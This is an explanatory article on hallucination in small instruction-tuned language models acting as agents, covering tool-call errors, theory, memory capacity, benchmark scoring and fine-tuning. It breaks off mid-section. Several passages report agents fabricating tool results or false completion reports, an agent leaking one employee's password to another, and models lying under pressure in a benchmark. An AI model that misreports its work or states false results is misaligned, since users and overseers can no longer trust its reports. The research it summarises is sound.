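# Hallucination in small instruction-tuned language models used as agents

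## What hallucination means when a small chat model acts

Hallucination in a language model is plausible content that is false or unsupported by the model's input. Researchers first used the word for machine translations unrelated to the source sentence, as Liu, Gangal and colleagues recount in *A Unified Definition of Hallucination* (2025), and later for fluent but false statements about the world. In medicine the word means perceiving something without a stimulus, but a model's hallucination is text, which often shows no sign of being made up, as Cossio notes in *A comprehensive taxonomy of hallucinations in Large Language Models* (2025).

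An agent is a language model that runs in a loop, choosing actions and receiving their results until it gives a final answer. Its hallucinations can appear in its actions as well as its text, for example as a false tool name or account number. Fabrication is hallucination in which the model states a value or result it never obtained, or claims to have taken an action it never completed.

### From text prediction to tool calls

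*Notes on Generative AI for Mathematical Research* (2026) describes a language model as "a machine for continuing text". Software cuts the text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words. The model computes a probability for every token that could come next, the software picks one and appends it, and the cycle repeats. No step looks anything up. The model works only from the text so far, called the context, and its parameters, the numbers that set the strength of the connections inside it.

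Training sets those numbers. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes pretraining as a process in which developers expose the model to billions or trillions of examples and an algorithm adjusts those parameters when the model makes mistakes. The pretrained model can continue a question with an answer or with more questions. Instruction tuning trains it further on example requests and answers, so that it responds as an assistant.

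A small model has up to about 14 billion parameters, most often under 8 billion, and runs on one ordinary machine. At half a byte per parameter, a common compression, 8 billion parameters take about 4 gigabytes, which a laptop can hold. *Small Language Models are the Future of Agentic AI* (2025), a position paper from researchers at NVIDIA, sets the limit nearer 10 billion. It reports that serving a 7-billion-parameter model takes 10 to 30 times less time, energy and computation than serving one of 70 to 175 billion. A local model also works offline, and its owner's data can stay on the machine. The paper argues that most steps in an agent's work are narrow and repetitive, so they seldom need a large general-purpose model. A survey from the same year, *Small Language Models for Agentic Systems* (2025), likewise recommends using small models by default and large ones as a fallback for hard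 cases.

The model outputs only text, and the software around it, called the harness, turns that text into action. *Natural-Language Agent Harnesses* (2026) lists what a harness controls, including what the model sees, which tools it may call, how results come back and when the run may stop. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) strictly separates reasoning, which the model does, from execution, which the harness does. To use a tool, the model writes a tool call, which is structured text that names a function and its arguments. The harness reads the call, runs the function and adds the output to the context, and the model continues from there.

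### Five ways to get a stock count wrong

Suppose a user asks how many kettles with product code KT-204 are in the Leeds warehouse. The agent has one tool, `get_stock(sku, warehouse)`, where `sku` is the product code. The prompt describes the tool and lists the warehouse codes, including W07 for Leeds. In a correct run, the model writes a call with KT-204 and W07, the harness queries the stock database, which returns 14, and the model answers that Leeds has 14 units. False content can enter even this short run at five points.

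The model may skip the tool call and simply write that Leeds has 23 kettles. The harness finds no tool call in the text, treats the sentence as the final answer and ends the run. The model is likely to answer such a question with a number whether or not it has queried the database. In *Measuring What Tool-Using LLM Agents Actually Do*, Gurram (2026) found that agents, some built on large proprietary models, reported results this way on simulated tools. The answer is a fabrication even if Leeds does have 23 kettles, because the model never looked up the figure.

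A small chat model may call a tool that does not exist, such as `check_inventory`. *LLM-based Agents Suffer from Hallucinations* (Lin, Ning and colleagues, 2025) describes a travel agent that calls a tool for "Kyoto travel info" when the system offers only one for recommending tourist spots. A harness can easily catch this error by looking up the tool's name. The danger is that the model may then make up a result, such as a stock figure after calling `check_inventory`.

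If the prompt doesn't list the warehouse codes and the user writes only "Leeds", the model may guess the code that the tool requires, such as LDS-01. The call is well formed, but the database may reject it if no warehouse has that code. If LDS-01 is a depot for returned goods, the database returns the correct count for that depot, and the model repeats it accurately. The reported number is then grounded, meaning that the tool output supports it, but the answer about Leeds is still wrong. The model could have prevented this by asking the user for the code.

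A model can also make the correct call and receive null, the marker that programs use for a missing value. If the database returns null for the stock on a shelf, it has no figure, so a model that reports zero has invented the claim that the shelf is empty. The failure is unsignalled when the tool output also reports success, because the missing value is then the only sign of a problem. *Fabrication After Tool Failure* (2026) tests eight types of tool failure, including empty results of this kind.

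Finally, the tool returns 14 and the model reports 14, but it adds that more stock arrives on Thursday, though no delivery date appears anywhere in the run. A check of the stock figure alone would pass the kettle answer despite the unsupported delivery date. *MIRAGE-Bench* (Zhang, Sun and colleagues, 2025) describes a close parallel. An agent was asking a colleague to approve deleting some software repositories when she raised a question outside its task. It answered "1-2 weeks", an estimate with no basis in its context.

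### When a false value becomes an action

When a chat model gives a wrong stock figure, a person decides what to do with it, but an agent may use the figure directly in its next step. If the warehouse agent also had a tool for placing orders, treating a null as zero could lead it to order 200 kettles.

Zhang and colleagues describe a case with worse consequences in a simulated workplace. An agent had to write to two employees, Mike Chen and Mark Johnson, about their passwords. After messaging Mike, it tried to open Mark's conversation with a badly written click command, and the text of the page still showed the conversation with Mike. The agent carried on as if the click had worked and sent Mark's password to Mike.

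The person who relies on an agent often sees only its last message. In *MCAIR*, a study of agents built on Qwen3-8B, Qwen3-14B and Gemma3-12B, Xu, Song and colleagues (2026) worry about false reports of completion because users increasingly read the report and not the record of the run. Someone who reads "zero units in stock" cannot tell whether the agent found a zero in the database, reported a null as zero or never ran a query. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* adds that people have fewer chances to step in before an agent's error does harm.

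One advantage of agents over chat is that the harness can log every call and output, so a program can check whether a call took place and whether the number in the answer appears in the logged output. A chat answer from memory, such as one about a medieval treaty, has no such log. *What makes a harness a harness* (2026) recommends using ordinary code in this way to compare the agent's claims with the real state of things.

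### The survey's formal picture

Lin and colleagues model an agent's work as a partially observable Markov decision process, a standard mathematical description of choosing actions when the true situation is hidden. In their notation:

E = (S, A, T, G, O, Z, R, γ)

S is the set of possible states of the world, here the actual contents of the shelves and the database. A is the set of actions, and T gives the probability of each next state after an action. G holds the goals that users may set. O is the set of observations, such as tool outputs, and Z determines which observation the agent receives. R is a numerical reward, and γ, which is at least 0 and less than 1, makes later rewards count for less. A warehouse agent in daily use may never receive a reward, so R and γ matter mostly in training.

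Since the agent cannot see the state directly, it works from a belief state, which is its current picture of the world. On each loop, it forms a plan from that belief and the goal, turns the plan into an action, receives an observation, stores it in memory and updates the belief. In a simple agent, the belief exists only in the context and in what the model computes from it. When the model reports 23 units without calling a tool, the belief now includes a number that did not come from any observation.

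The survey defines agent hallucinations as made-up or mistaken operations that result from overconfident behaviour, and sorts them by the stage at which they occur.

| Type | What goes wrong | In the warehouse |
|---|---|---|
| Reasoning | The plan looks plausible but is flawed or unsupported | The agent plans to look up the company's total stock, though the user asked about Leeds |
| Execution | The agent picks a non-existent or irrelevant tool, or gets the arguments wrong | It calls `check_inventory`, or invents LDS-01 |
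| Perception | The agent's observation departs from the real environment | It takes a photographed label reading 14 for 74 |
| Memorisation | The agent relies on outdated, conflated or invented memories | It gives last week's count as today's |
| Communication | Agents pass wrong information to one another | It tells a purchasing agent that 40 units remain |

The scheme shows clearly how an early error affects later stages, but it fits two of the warehouse errors badly. The sentence about Thursday arises in the final report to the user, which is not one of the survey's stages, and a null that turns into a zero falls somewhere between perception and belief updating. The definition is also very broad. "Erroneous operations" could cover almost any mistake, and the survey even attributes some perception hallucinations to faulty sensors.

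### Lying, incapacity and malformed calls

Liu and colleagues define hallucination more narrowly. To call an output a hallucination, one must first specify a reference world (the stock database, for example), the part of it that the model can see, and a rule for settling conflicts between sources. The output is a hallucination if at least one of its claims is false in that world. Their example for agents is a payment page whose only buttons read "Confirm Payment" and "Cancel". An agent that tries to click a "Submit" button there is hallucinating because it has a false picture of the page. They class a poor plan based on a true picture as a planning error.

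Under this definition, a claim counts as unknown if the reference world doesn't determine whether it is true, so the claim about the Thursday delivery would not count as a hallucination if the database held no delivery dates. For agents, it seems more useful to ask whether anything in the run supports the claim, because a harness can test that without knowing the actual delivery date.

Agents also take wrong actions because they lack the ability to do the task. Zhang and colleagues treat hallucinated actions as a subset of wrong ones and attribute many of the rest to missing domain knowledge, bad planning or a context too short to hold the history. The password case contains both kinds of error. The agent botched the click because it didn't know how the web commands worked, then hallucinated when it proceeded as if Mark's conversation were open. A warehouse agent that checks only Leeds when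 the user wanted every site, and reports that it checked only Leeds, has failed at its task without asserting anything false.

Ren, Agarwal and colleagues (2025), in *The MASK Benchmark*, define lying as stating something that differs from one's belief with the intent that the listener accept it, so a false statement alone is not a lie. They estimate a model's belief from its answers to neutral questions, then pressure it to say something else. Across 27 models from five families, accuracy rose with training compute (a rank correlation of 0.87) while honesty fell (−0.60). Small models can also lie in this sense. *Can LLMs Lie?* (2025) mainly tests Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, with prompts that order or encourage falsehood.

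The warehouse agent has no such prompt, and no one can infer intent from a log that shows a null followed by a zero. Xu and colleagues therefore describe a false report of completion as a mismatch between the report and the run, and do not treat it as evidence of deliberate deception. An agent that admits it could not finish is faithful by their definition.

A malformed call is a different kind of error, one of format. The model leaves out a bracket, or writes a Python example where the harness expects JSON, a format of labelled fields that programs can read. This is common among very small models. *Beyond Fluent Generation* (2026) counted 658 failures in tests of models under 2 billion parameters. In 588 of them, the evaluator could not recover valid JSON, and in only three was the recorded error a wrong value. Other failed outputs may also have contained wrong values, because the evaluator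 recorded only the earliest error in each.

Correcting the format of a model's output can expose false content. *The Constraint Tax* (2026) tested small models with software that forces every output into a valid format. More outputs were valid, but errors shifted into outputs with the right form and the wrong content. A harness can retry when the JSON is broken, but it has no such cue when valid JSON contains an invented warehouse code. For this reason, *MCPEvol-Bench* (2026), a test of agents whose tools change over time, classifies syntax errors separately from values with no basis in the context.

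### Large models

Large models make these errors as well. *How Much Do LLMs Hallucinate in Document Q&A Scenarios?* (2026) tested 35 models on trap questions, which invite an invented answer, with documents of up to 32,000 tokens in their context. At its best setting, Llama 3.1 8B fabricated answers to 40.0% of them. The 70-billion-parameter version did worse, at 49.5%, and the 405-billion version fabricated 26.5%, about level with the far smaller Qwen3 8B at 27.5%. The test used document questions rather than agent runs, and the Llama 3.1 models date from 2024, but Zhang and colleagues also found hallucinated actions in the strongest agents of 2025. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* judged that hallucinations had generally become less likely over the previous year, but found that leading models still gave confident wrong answers at significant rates. Parameter count limits how many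 facts a model can store, but it is a poor guide to how often the model fabricates.

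## Why small models write fluently about facts they do not hold

When a language model answers from memory, the software picks a next token even if the model's parameters contain nothing about the fact. Suppose a user asks for the birthday of a little-known chemist. The model can produce a fluent sentence because its training text contains many sentences that give birthdays. If it has no information about the date, it may spread its probability evenly over the whole year, which accurately reflects its ignorance. The software then picks one date, and the user sees no sign in the answer that the model gave every other date the same probability.

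Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) asked DeepSeek-V3, a model of about 600 billion parameters, three times for the birthday of Adam Kalai, the first author, and told it to answer only if it knew. It gave three different dates, all wrong. Their paper, *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, proves that pretraining leads to such errors even when every sentence in the training text is true, and argues that the usual way of scoring models helps the errors survive later training.

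### From judging statements to writing them

The proof compares writing with the seemingly easier task of judging whether a finished statement is valid or an error. In the test, half of the statements are valid and come from the training distribution, which is the whole population of text from which the training data are sampled. The other half are plausible errors, all equally likely to be chosen.

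Any language model can take this test, because it gives every statement a probability. Used as a judge, the model accepts a statement if that probability is above 1/|E|, where |E| is the number of plausible errors, and rejects it otherwise. Kalai and colleagues prove that

err ≥ 2 · err_IIV − |V|/|E| − δ

Here err is the share of the model's own statements that are errors, err_IIV (for "Is-It-Valid") is the share of test statements that the judge gets wrong, and |V| is the number of valid statements. The last term, δ, measures miscalibration as the gap between how often statements above the threshold occur in the training distribution and how often the model writes them.

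Because half the test is valid text and half is errors, twice the judge's error rate equals the share of errors it accepts plus the share of valid text it rejects. Suppose it accepts a tenth of all the errors. Each of those has a probability above 1/|E|, so together they make up more than a tenth of the model's output. Suppose it also rejects a fifth of the valid text. A calibrated model writes below-threshold statements about as often as they occur in the training distribution, so they make up about a fifth of its output. Valid statements can account for only a little of that fifth, because there are |V| of them and each has a probability of at most 1/|E|. The rest must be errors, and adding them to the accepted errors gives the bound.

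The bound is most severe for birthdays about which the model has no information. Each person on the list has one true date and 364 false ones. The model gives every statement the same probability, just below the threshold, so the judge rejects them all, including the true ones, and gets half of the test wrong. No statement lies above the threshold, so δ is zero, and the bound is 2 × 0.5 − 1/364, or about 99.7%. The model's actual error rate is also about 99.7%, since it gives the right date once in 365 tries.

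Pretraining tends to keep δ small, which matters because the bound would mean little if δ were usually large. Training lowers a loss, the average of −log p over real text, where p is the probability the model gives that text. If the model gives too much or too little probability to the above-threshold statements as a group, multiplying all their probabilities by the same factor would lower the loss, so training can still reduce it. The paper shows that δ is exactly the slope of the loss in that direction. It also reprints OpenAI's charts for GPT-4, which show good calibration on multiple-choice questions after pretraining.

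A model can still avoid every error if it answers a fixed list of questions from a database and responds "I don't know" to all others. The same bound implies that such a model is badly calibrated, because it no longer writes like its training text. Kalai and colleagues therefore call hallucination inevitable only for pretrained models with no further training.

The theory assumes clean training text. According to the 2025 paper, real text, with its mistakes and half-truths, should produce more errors. An earlier framework by Kalai and Vempala has no notion of truth beyond the training distribution, as *Innovation* (2026) points out. In that framework, a model trained on Wikipedia hallucinates whenever it writes a statement that Wikipedia lacks, even a true one. The 2025 paper instead sorts statements into valid and erroneous ones, which is closer to what a user means by a false answer.

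### Facts that appear only once

Some facts, such as people's birthdays, follow no pattern, so knowing many of them does not help a model predict another. For these facts, the error rate depends on how much the training text leaves out. Kalai and colleagues use the singleton rate to estimate how much is left out. This rate is the number of facts that appear exactly once divided by the number of statements in the training data.

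In a hypothetical training text with 1,000 birthday statements, 50 famous people account for 800, at 16 mentions each, and the other 200 each concern a different person. The singleton rate, the share of statements about people mentioned only once, is 20%. Alan Turing's "missing-mass" estimator, which I. J. Good published in 1953, uses this share to estimate how often the next statement will concern someone new. If users ask about people in the same proportions, about one question in five concerns a person whose birthday is not in the training text. A calibrated pretrained model answers such questions about as often as they are answered in the training distribution, and it can only guess the date.

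In this argument, the model invents dates for people missing from the text. It may have memorised the 200 birthdays that appeared once, but they matter because their number indicates how many more are missing.

The exact theorem allows for chance. With N training statements and 364 wrong dates per person, it holds with at least 99% probability that

err ≥ singleton rate − 2/364 − (35 + 6 ln N)/√N − δ

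For N = 1,000, the third term is about 2.4, so the lower bound is negative and does not constrain the error rate. For N = 100 million, the term is about 0.015, so if the singleton rate is 20%, any calibrated model must have an error rate of at least about 18%. The paper also proves that some calibrated method comes close to this bound, with an error rate of at most about 20.1% in the same case.

This formula does not include model size. A model of any size lacks a fact that is missing from its training text. For example, an agent has to query the database to find out how many kettles a Leeds warehouse has in stock this morning.

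Model size matters through a different cause of error, which the paper calls poor models. If a model cannot judge statements well under any setting of its parameters, the same bound means it will write errors. The paper's example is the trigram model, an old design that predicts each word from the previous two. Given "She lost it and was completely out of" or the same sentence with "He", a trigram model has only "out of" to predict from. It makes the same prediction for both sentences, so it must be wrong at least half the time across the two when completing them with "her mind" or "his mind". Modern small models handle pronouns easily, but the same reasoning should apply to a model with too little capacity for the facts in its training text, including facts repeated many times.

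### What fits in a billion parameters

A model needs little space to store grammar because a few patterns govern every sentence. Each page of training text repeats them. The article accompanying OpenAI's paper *Why language models hallucinate* (2025) contrasts spelling and matching brackets, where errors disappear as models grow, with a pet's birthday. An algorithm can learn to tell cats from dogs in photographs, but it cannot work out a pet's birthday from a photograph, so it has to store each date separately.

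Allen-Zhu and Li (2024), in *Physics of Language Models*, measured how much a model can store this way. They trained models from scratch on biographies of invented people, each with a birth date, birth city, university, subject, employer and city of work. They chose these details at random, so a model could not infer one person's from another's. They then calculated the minimum number of bits needed to store the facts as accurately as the model did, and divided by its number of parameters. Models of many sizes and designs stored about 2 bits per parameter after about 1,000 exposures to each fact, while GPT-2-style models stored about 1 bit per parameter after 100 exposures.

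Morris, Sitawarin and colleagues (2025) found a higher figure in *How much do language models memorize?*, about 3.6 bits per parameter in models of 500,000 to 1.5 billion parameters. They trained models on random data, which contain no patterns to learn, so any prediction better than chance had to come from memory. Allen-Zhu and Li counted knowledge that a model can use to answer questions, which may explain part of the difference. *Incompressible Knowledge Probes* (2026) combines the two results into a range of 2 to 4 bits per parameter.

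A model with 1 billion parameters would therefore hold 2 to 3.6 billion bits, or 250 to 450 megabytes. One invented biography takes about 50 bits. The birth date has 67,200 possible values, so it takes about 16 bits. The city, university, subject and employer take about 31 more, and the name takes a few. The city of work adds none because it follows from the employer.

| Training condition | Bits per parameter | Capacity of a 1-billion-parameter model | Biographies, roughly |
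|---|---|---|---|
| Each fact appears 1,000 times | 2 | 250 MB | 40 million |
| Each fact appears 100 times | 1 | 125 MB | 20 million |
| 1,000 times, then compression to 4 bits per parameter | 0.7 | 88 MB | 14 million |
| 100 times, with seven parts junk text to one part useful | 0.05 | 6 MB | 1 million |

The lower rows are closer to the conditions of a small model on a laptop. An 8-billion-parameter model compressed to 4 bits per parameter to fit on a laptop would keep 5.6 billion bits of knowledge instead of 16 billion. Allen-Zhu and Li tried only one compression method, and others may lose less. Compression to 8 bits caused no loss of knowledge in their tests.

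In the junk-text result, the loss depended on how often the model had seen each useful fact. Junk cut the capacity for useful facts by a factor of 20 at 100 exposures, but by a factor of only 1.3 at 1,000. A model with little spare capacity therefore keeps famous facts but loses most moderately rare ones. Marking the useful text with a special token, much as a web address marks a Wikipedia page, reduced the loss at 100 exposures from 20-fold to twofold. These results fit earlier work on real text. *Quantifying Memorization Across Neural Language Models* (Carlini, Lee and colleagues, 2022) found that models reproduce more of their training data as they grow and as passages recur more often.

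The singleton rate probably understates the problem for a small model. A birthday that appears 30 times in the training text is not a singleton, but a 1-billion-parameter model may still fail to store it because other facts take up its capacity. The model will still have learned how to write sentences about birthdays from millions of other examples.

No one knows how many parameters a model would need to store the world's facts. Allen-Zhu and Li estimate that a well-trained 7-billion-parameter model could hold more than all the knowledge in English Wikipedia and English-language textbooks. Lu and colleagues (2024), cited in *Incompressible Knowledge Probes*, estimate that storing all of Wikidata, a large public database of facts, would take about 1,000 billion parameters and 100 passes through the data. The estimates cover different collections and assume different amounts of repetition.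 The first also depends on a guess about how many bits 20 billion words contain.

### Why guessing pays in a test

A small model lacks some facts because its storage is limited, but later training could still teach it to write "I don't know" instead of answering anyway. Kalai and colleagues attribute much of this guessing to how the field scores its tests.

Most tests give one point for a right answer and nothing for a wrong answer or an abstention. Guessing can therefore raise a score but never lower it, so abstaining is never the best choice. "Why Language Models Hallucinate" examines ten widely used benchmarks and finds that nine score answers only as right or wrong, with no credit for saying "I don't know". The tenth, WildBench, may score "I don't know" below an answer that contains hallucinations.

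The authors propose telling the model to answer only if its confidence is above a threshold t, and taking off t/(1 − t) points for each error. A model that is right with probability p can then expect

p − (1 − p) · t/(1 − t)

points from answering and zero from abstaining. The two are equal when p = t, so answering pays only above the threshold.

At a threshold of t = 0.75, the penalty for a wrong answer is 3. Without the penalty, a guess that is 60% likely to be right earns 0.6 points on average and abstaining earns 0, so the model should guess. With the penalty, the guess earns 0.6 − 0.4 × 3 = −0.6 points on average, so the model should abstain. (The paper prints the penalty for this threshold as 2, but its formula gives 3.) Thresholds of 0.5 and 0.9 give penalties of 1 and 9.

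OpenAI reports results for two of its models on SimpleQA, a test of short factual questions. o4-mini answered 24% correctly and 75% incorrectly, and abstained on 1%. The newer gpt-5-thinking-mini answered 22% correctly and 26% incorrectly, and abstained on 52%. o4-mini ranks first if only correct answers count, but if each error loses a point, it scores −51 per hundred questions and the newer model scores −4. OpenAI has not disclosed the size of either model, so this comparison shows the effect of scoring, not of parameter count.

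The argument about incentives is less secure than the theorem. The paper does not train models under each scoring rule and compare them, and OpenAI concedes in its article that evaluations do not directly cause hallucinations. They influence what developers choose to train for. Adding a search tool does not remove the incentive to guess, because a model that finds nothing still gains by guessing if the test does not penalize errors.

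### Whether small models bluff more

According to OpenAI's article, small models need not bluff more than large ones, even though they hold fewer facts and scoring rewards guesses. For example, a model that has learned no Māori can simply decline a question in Māori, while a model that has learned some has to estimate how likely its answer is to be right. The article adds that being calibrated takes much less computation than being accurate.

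The best available test is AA-Omniscience, a benchmark from Artificial Analysis, a company that compares AI models. It has 6,000 questions on 42 topics, from law to software, each with a short exact answer (Jackson, Keating and colleagues, *AA-Omniscience*, 2025). The model gets no tools or documents, and is told to say so if it does not know, because that is better than a wrong answer. A second model grades each reply. For a question about the heating value of coke, "24.8" is right, "25" is partly right and "28.0" is wrong.

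The benchmark's hallucination rate is

wrong / (wrong + partly right + abstained)

If no answers are partly right, this rate is the number of wrong answers divided by the total number of wrong answers and abstentions. It measures how often a model answers wrongly when it fails to give the right answer, so a user who wants to know how many false statements to expect can easily misread it.

Suppose a small model answers 10 of 100 questions correctly and 60 incorrectly, and abstains on 30. Its hallucination rate, the number of wrong answers divided by wrong answers plus abstentions, is 60/90, or 67%. A large model answers 50 correctly and 40 incorrectly, and abstains on 10, for a rate of 40/50, or 80%. The small model has the lower hallucination rate even though it gave 20 more wrong answers. The benchmark's main score, the Omniscience Index, subtracts wrong answers from right ones, so the large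 model ranks higher, with +10 to the small model's −50.

Alibaba's Qwen3.5 family shows this reversal. Artificial Analysis' *Qwen3.5 small models* (2026) covers the versions with 4 and 9 billion parameters, and an earlier Artificial Analysis article (2026) covers the 397-billion version. The table also includes the 2.6-billion-parameter MiniCPM5-2B, from a September Artificial Analysis article (2026), and GPT-5, from the original paper. The figures for two 8-billion-parameter LFM models are the developer's own, from the model card reproduced in Interfaze's *LFM2.5 8B A1B*. The numbers of wrong answers are calculated from the published rates.

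| Model | Right, per 100 | Wrong, per 100 | Partly right or abstained | Hallucination rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MiniCPM5-2B | 8 | 20 | 72 | 22% |
| Qwen3.5 4B | 13 | 70 | 17 | 80% |
| LFM2-8B-A1B | 7 | 86 | 7 | 93% |
| LFM2.5-8B-A1B | 9 | 33 | 58 | 37% |
| Qwen3.5 9B | 15 | 70 | 15 | 82% |
| Qwen3.5 397B | 30 | 62 | 8 | 88% |
| GPT-5 (high) | 39 | 49 | 12 | 81% |

Within the Qwen3.5 family, larger models answer a larger share of questions correctly, as the storage estimates predict. Jackson and colleagues found a clear link between size and accuracy across models with public parameter counts. The link is weaker when comparing models from different developers. Both 8-billion-parameter LFM models got fewer answers right than Qwen3.5 4B. Better training does little to make up for limited storage capacity. Between Qwen3 4B and Qwen3.5 4B, the score on Artificial Analysis's general intelligence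 index rose from 18 to 27, while the share of correct answers on AA-Omniscience went from 12.7% to 12.8%. Larger models show a similar gap between general intelligence and knowledge. In April 2026, Artificial Analysis (2026) judged Qwen3.5 27B and Gemma 4 31B about level with GPT-5 in general intelligence, but they scored −42 and −45 on the Omniscience Index, compared with −10 for GPT-5.

The hallucination rate does not follow model size. The largest Qwen model has a higher rate than the 4-billion-parameter one, though it gives fewer wrong answers because it holds more facts. The two LFM models are the same size and hold nearly the same number of facts, but the later one has a rate of 37%, compared with 93% for the earlier one. The developer attributes the drop to reasoning, more pretraining and large-scale reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from rewards.

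The spread is wider still among the smallest models. In May 2026, Artificial Analysis' *OpenBMB has released MiniCPM5-1B (Non-reasoning), the leading 1B open-weights model* (2026) reported an Omniscience Index of −1 for that model, because it declined the vast majority of questions. Qwen3.5 0.8B, which is slightly smaller, scored −89 without its reasoning mode, so it answered at least 89% of questions wrongly. By September, Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience* listed MiniCPM5-1B's hallucination rate of 1% as the lowest of any model tested. The model scored well by answering almost nothing, and a 1% rate with an index of −1 leaves room for hardly any right answers.

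The current edition, Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1*, replaced the original in October 2026 and drops questions that had become too easy. Google's Gemini 4 Carbon and Gemini 4 Argon have the lowest hallucination rates, at 4%, followed by LFM3-1.7B at 8%. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 answers the most questions correctly, at 79%. Its net score of 67 implies about 12 wrong answers per hundred questions and a hallucination rate of about 57%, seven times that of the 1.7-billion-parameter model. Few people would choose the small model for answering questions just because its hallucination rate is lower. According to its *Intelligence Benchmarking Methodology*, Artificial Analysis now counts accuracy and hallucination rate separately in its intelligence index and gives accuracy twice the weight.

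Small models usually give more wrong answers when they guess, because they know less, but as OpenAI points out, they can decline to answer instead. OpenAI's Māori example is an easy case, however, because the model knows no Māori and can refuse every question in the language. Most small models know a little about almost everything, so they have the harder task of picking out the questions they can answer.

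MiniCPM5-2B is one of the more cautious small models, but it is still far from answering only when it is likely to be right. It attempted 29% of the questions and got 8% right, so about seven in ten of its attempts were wrong. The Omniscience Index takes off one point per error, which corresponds to a confidence threshold of t = 0.5, so a model that answered only when it was more likely right than wrong would score above zero. MiniCPM5-2B scored −12, worse than if it had declined every question. The instructions don't specify how confident the model should be before answering, but a success rate of under 30% on attempted questions would be too low for most uses.

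When an agent declines to answer from memory, this is useful if it then calls a tool. Jackson and colleagues suggest that models with little knowledge and a low hallucination rate may suit agent work, because they can pass questions on to outside tools. AA-Omniscience gives the model no tools, so a low hallucination rate shows only that the model declines to answer from memory. A separate test is needed to show whether the same model would query the stock database, and whether it would make up a warehouse code when it did.

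## How instruction tuning teaches confident answers

Instruction tuning usually has two stages. In supervised fine-tuning, developers train the pretrained model on requests paired with answers that people or other models wrote. In preference training, people or software compare pairs of answers, and developers train the model to produce the preferred kind more often. Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), a common method, first trains a reward model to predict which answers raters prefer, then trains the chat model to produce answers that the reward model scores highly. Direct preference optimisation (DPO) trains the chat model on the pairs without a separate reward model.

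A model can learn the form of an answer while learning almost no new facts. In *Why Fine-Tuning Encourages Hallucinations and How to Fix It*, Kaplan, Gekhman and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen2.5-1.5B on 16,000 short factual questions, half of which it could already answer. In one run they updated only the attention layers, the parts of the network that move information between words. The model learned to answer in the required format and got 95% of the familiar questions right, but it learned only 1% of the new facts. Updating all layers taught it the new facts but had a drawback, described below. Ordinary fine-tuning datasets, however, are far smaller than the pretraining text, so they can add few facts. If nearly every request in them comes with a full answer, they still teach the model to answer every request.

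### Copying a stronger model's style

Developers often take the example answers from a stronger model, because this is cheaper than paying people to write them. In *The False Promise of Imitating Proprietary LLMs*, Gudibande, Wallace and colleagues (2023) tested this practice by fine-tuning GPT-2 (1.5 billion parameters) and the first LLaMA models (7 and 13 billion) on up to 150 million tokens of ChatGPT's answers, mostly from conversations that users had posted online. In a blind comparison on 255 prompts, crowd workers rated about 70% of the fine-tuned models' answers as equal to or better than ChatGPT's.

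Training the models to imitate ChatGPT lowered their accuracy on Natural Questions, a test of general knowledge. The 7-billion-parameter model fell from 17% correct to 10%, and the 13-billion-parameter model fell from 20% to 15%, while ChatGPT scored 31%. Over the same training, the share of answers that GPT-4 judged authoritative in tone rose from 57% to 98%. One imitation model explained a machine-learning method in ChatGPT's layout, with an overview, a list of differences and a closing summary, but the explanation was completely wrong.

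When Gudibande and colleagues instead trained the models on about 6,000 question-and-answer pairs that ChatGPT had written in the style of the test, the scores rose to 22% and 27%. They suspect that the earlier drop came partly from a mismatch between chatty training data and a test that requires short answers, so the models may not have lost all the facts they failed to state.

Small reasoning models now come from a similar process, called distillation. DeepSeek-R1, a very large model, writes out long reasoning before it answers. *Test-Time Scaling in Reasoning LLMs* (2026) describes how DeepSeek trained Qwen and Llama models of 1.5 to 32 billion parameters on R1's outputs, using supervised fine-tuning and no reinforcement learning. It reports that the Qwen versions were trained on about 800,000 samples. *Are Reasoning Models More Prone to Hallucination?* (Yao, Liu and colleagues, 2025)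 compares such models with their non-reasoning counterparts on two tests of factual recall.

| Model | Added training | TriviaQA, % correct | SimpleQA, % correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | Distillation from R1 | 63.2 → 47.2 | 7.2 → 3.9 |
| Qwen2.5 14B | Distillation from R1 | 64.3 → 58.6 | 5.1 → 5.2 |
| Qwen3 14B | Distillation from larger models | 60.6 → 62.3 | 7.8 → 5.2 |
| MiMo 7B | Reinforcement learning only | 45.4 → 15.5 | 4.9 → 1.8 |
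| GLM-4 9B | Fine-tuning, then reinforcement learning | 48.2 → 50.6 | 3.5 → 4.5 |

The Llama model answered a quarter fewer TriviaQA questions correctly, but Qwen3 14B hardly changed on average, and the GLM model, which had both kinds of training, improved slightly. Yao and colleagues tested finished models from several companies, so other differences in training could explain part of the pattern. Lower accuracy also does not always mean more false statements, because some distilled models repeated the same reasoning until they ran out of space and never gave an answer.

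The paper also measures overconfidence more directly, by asking each TriviaQA question ten times and treating the share of samples that agreed on an answer as the model's confidence. The gap between confidence and accuracy grew from 0.110 to 0.183 for Qwen3 14B, and from 0.112 to 0.127 for the distilled Qwen2.5 14B. The paper also reports that the distilled Llama model's internal activations carry less information about whether its answer will be right, but the figures given for this are identical to the model's TriviaQA scores, which suggests a copying error.

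*The Hallucination Dilemma* (Li and Ng, 2025) compared R1-distilled models with the ordinary instruction-tuned versions of Qwen2.5 and Llama 3.1. At 1.5, 7, 8 and 14 billion parameters, the distilled model hallucinated more on three benchmarks. In one of the three, the model picks the correct answer from two candidates, so that benchmark measures the model's judgement rather than its tendency to invent answers.

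A student model may inherit some of its errors from its teacher. *Learning to Reason for Factuality* (2025) found that DeepSeek-R1 and the 32-billion-parameter QwQ made more false claims in long answers than their non-reasoning counterparts. But R1 did better than its counterpart on the short questions that Yao and colleagues used, so a student's loss of factual accuracy doesn't necessarily reflect a loss in its teacher.

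### Facts the model never learned

A stronger model's answers contain facts that a small model trained on them lacks. Researchers had long suspected that training on such answers teaches a model to state things it has no basis for. Gekhman, Yona and colleagues tested this in *Does Fine-Tuning LLMs on New Knowledge Encourage Hallucinations?* (2024), using PaLM 2-S, the middle of Google's five PaLM 2 sizes. They do not give its parameter count.

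They first asked the pretrained model each factual question many times, using ten different sets of worked examples, and counted a fact as unknown if the model never answered correctly. They then fine-tuned the model on equal-sized datasets with different shares of unknown facts and tested it on other questions.

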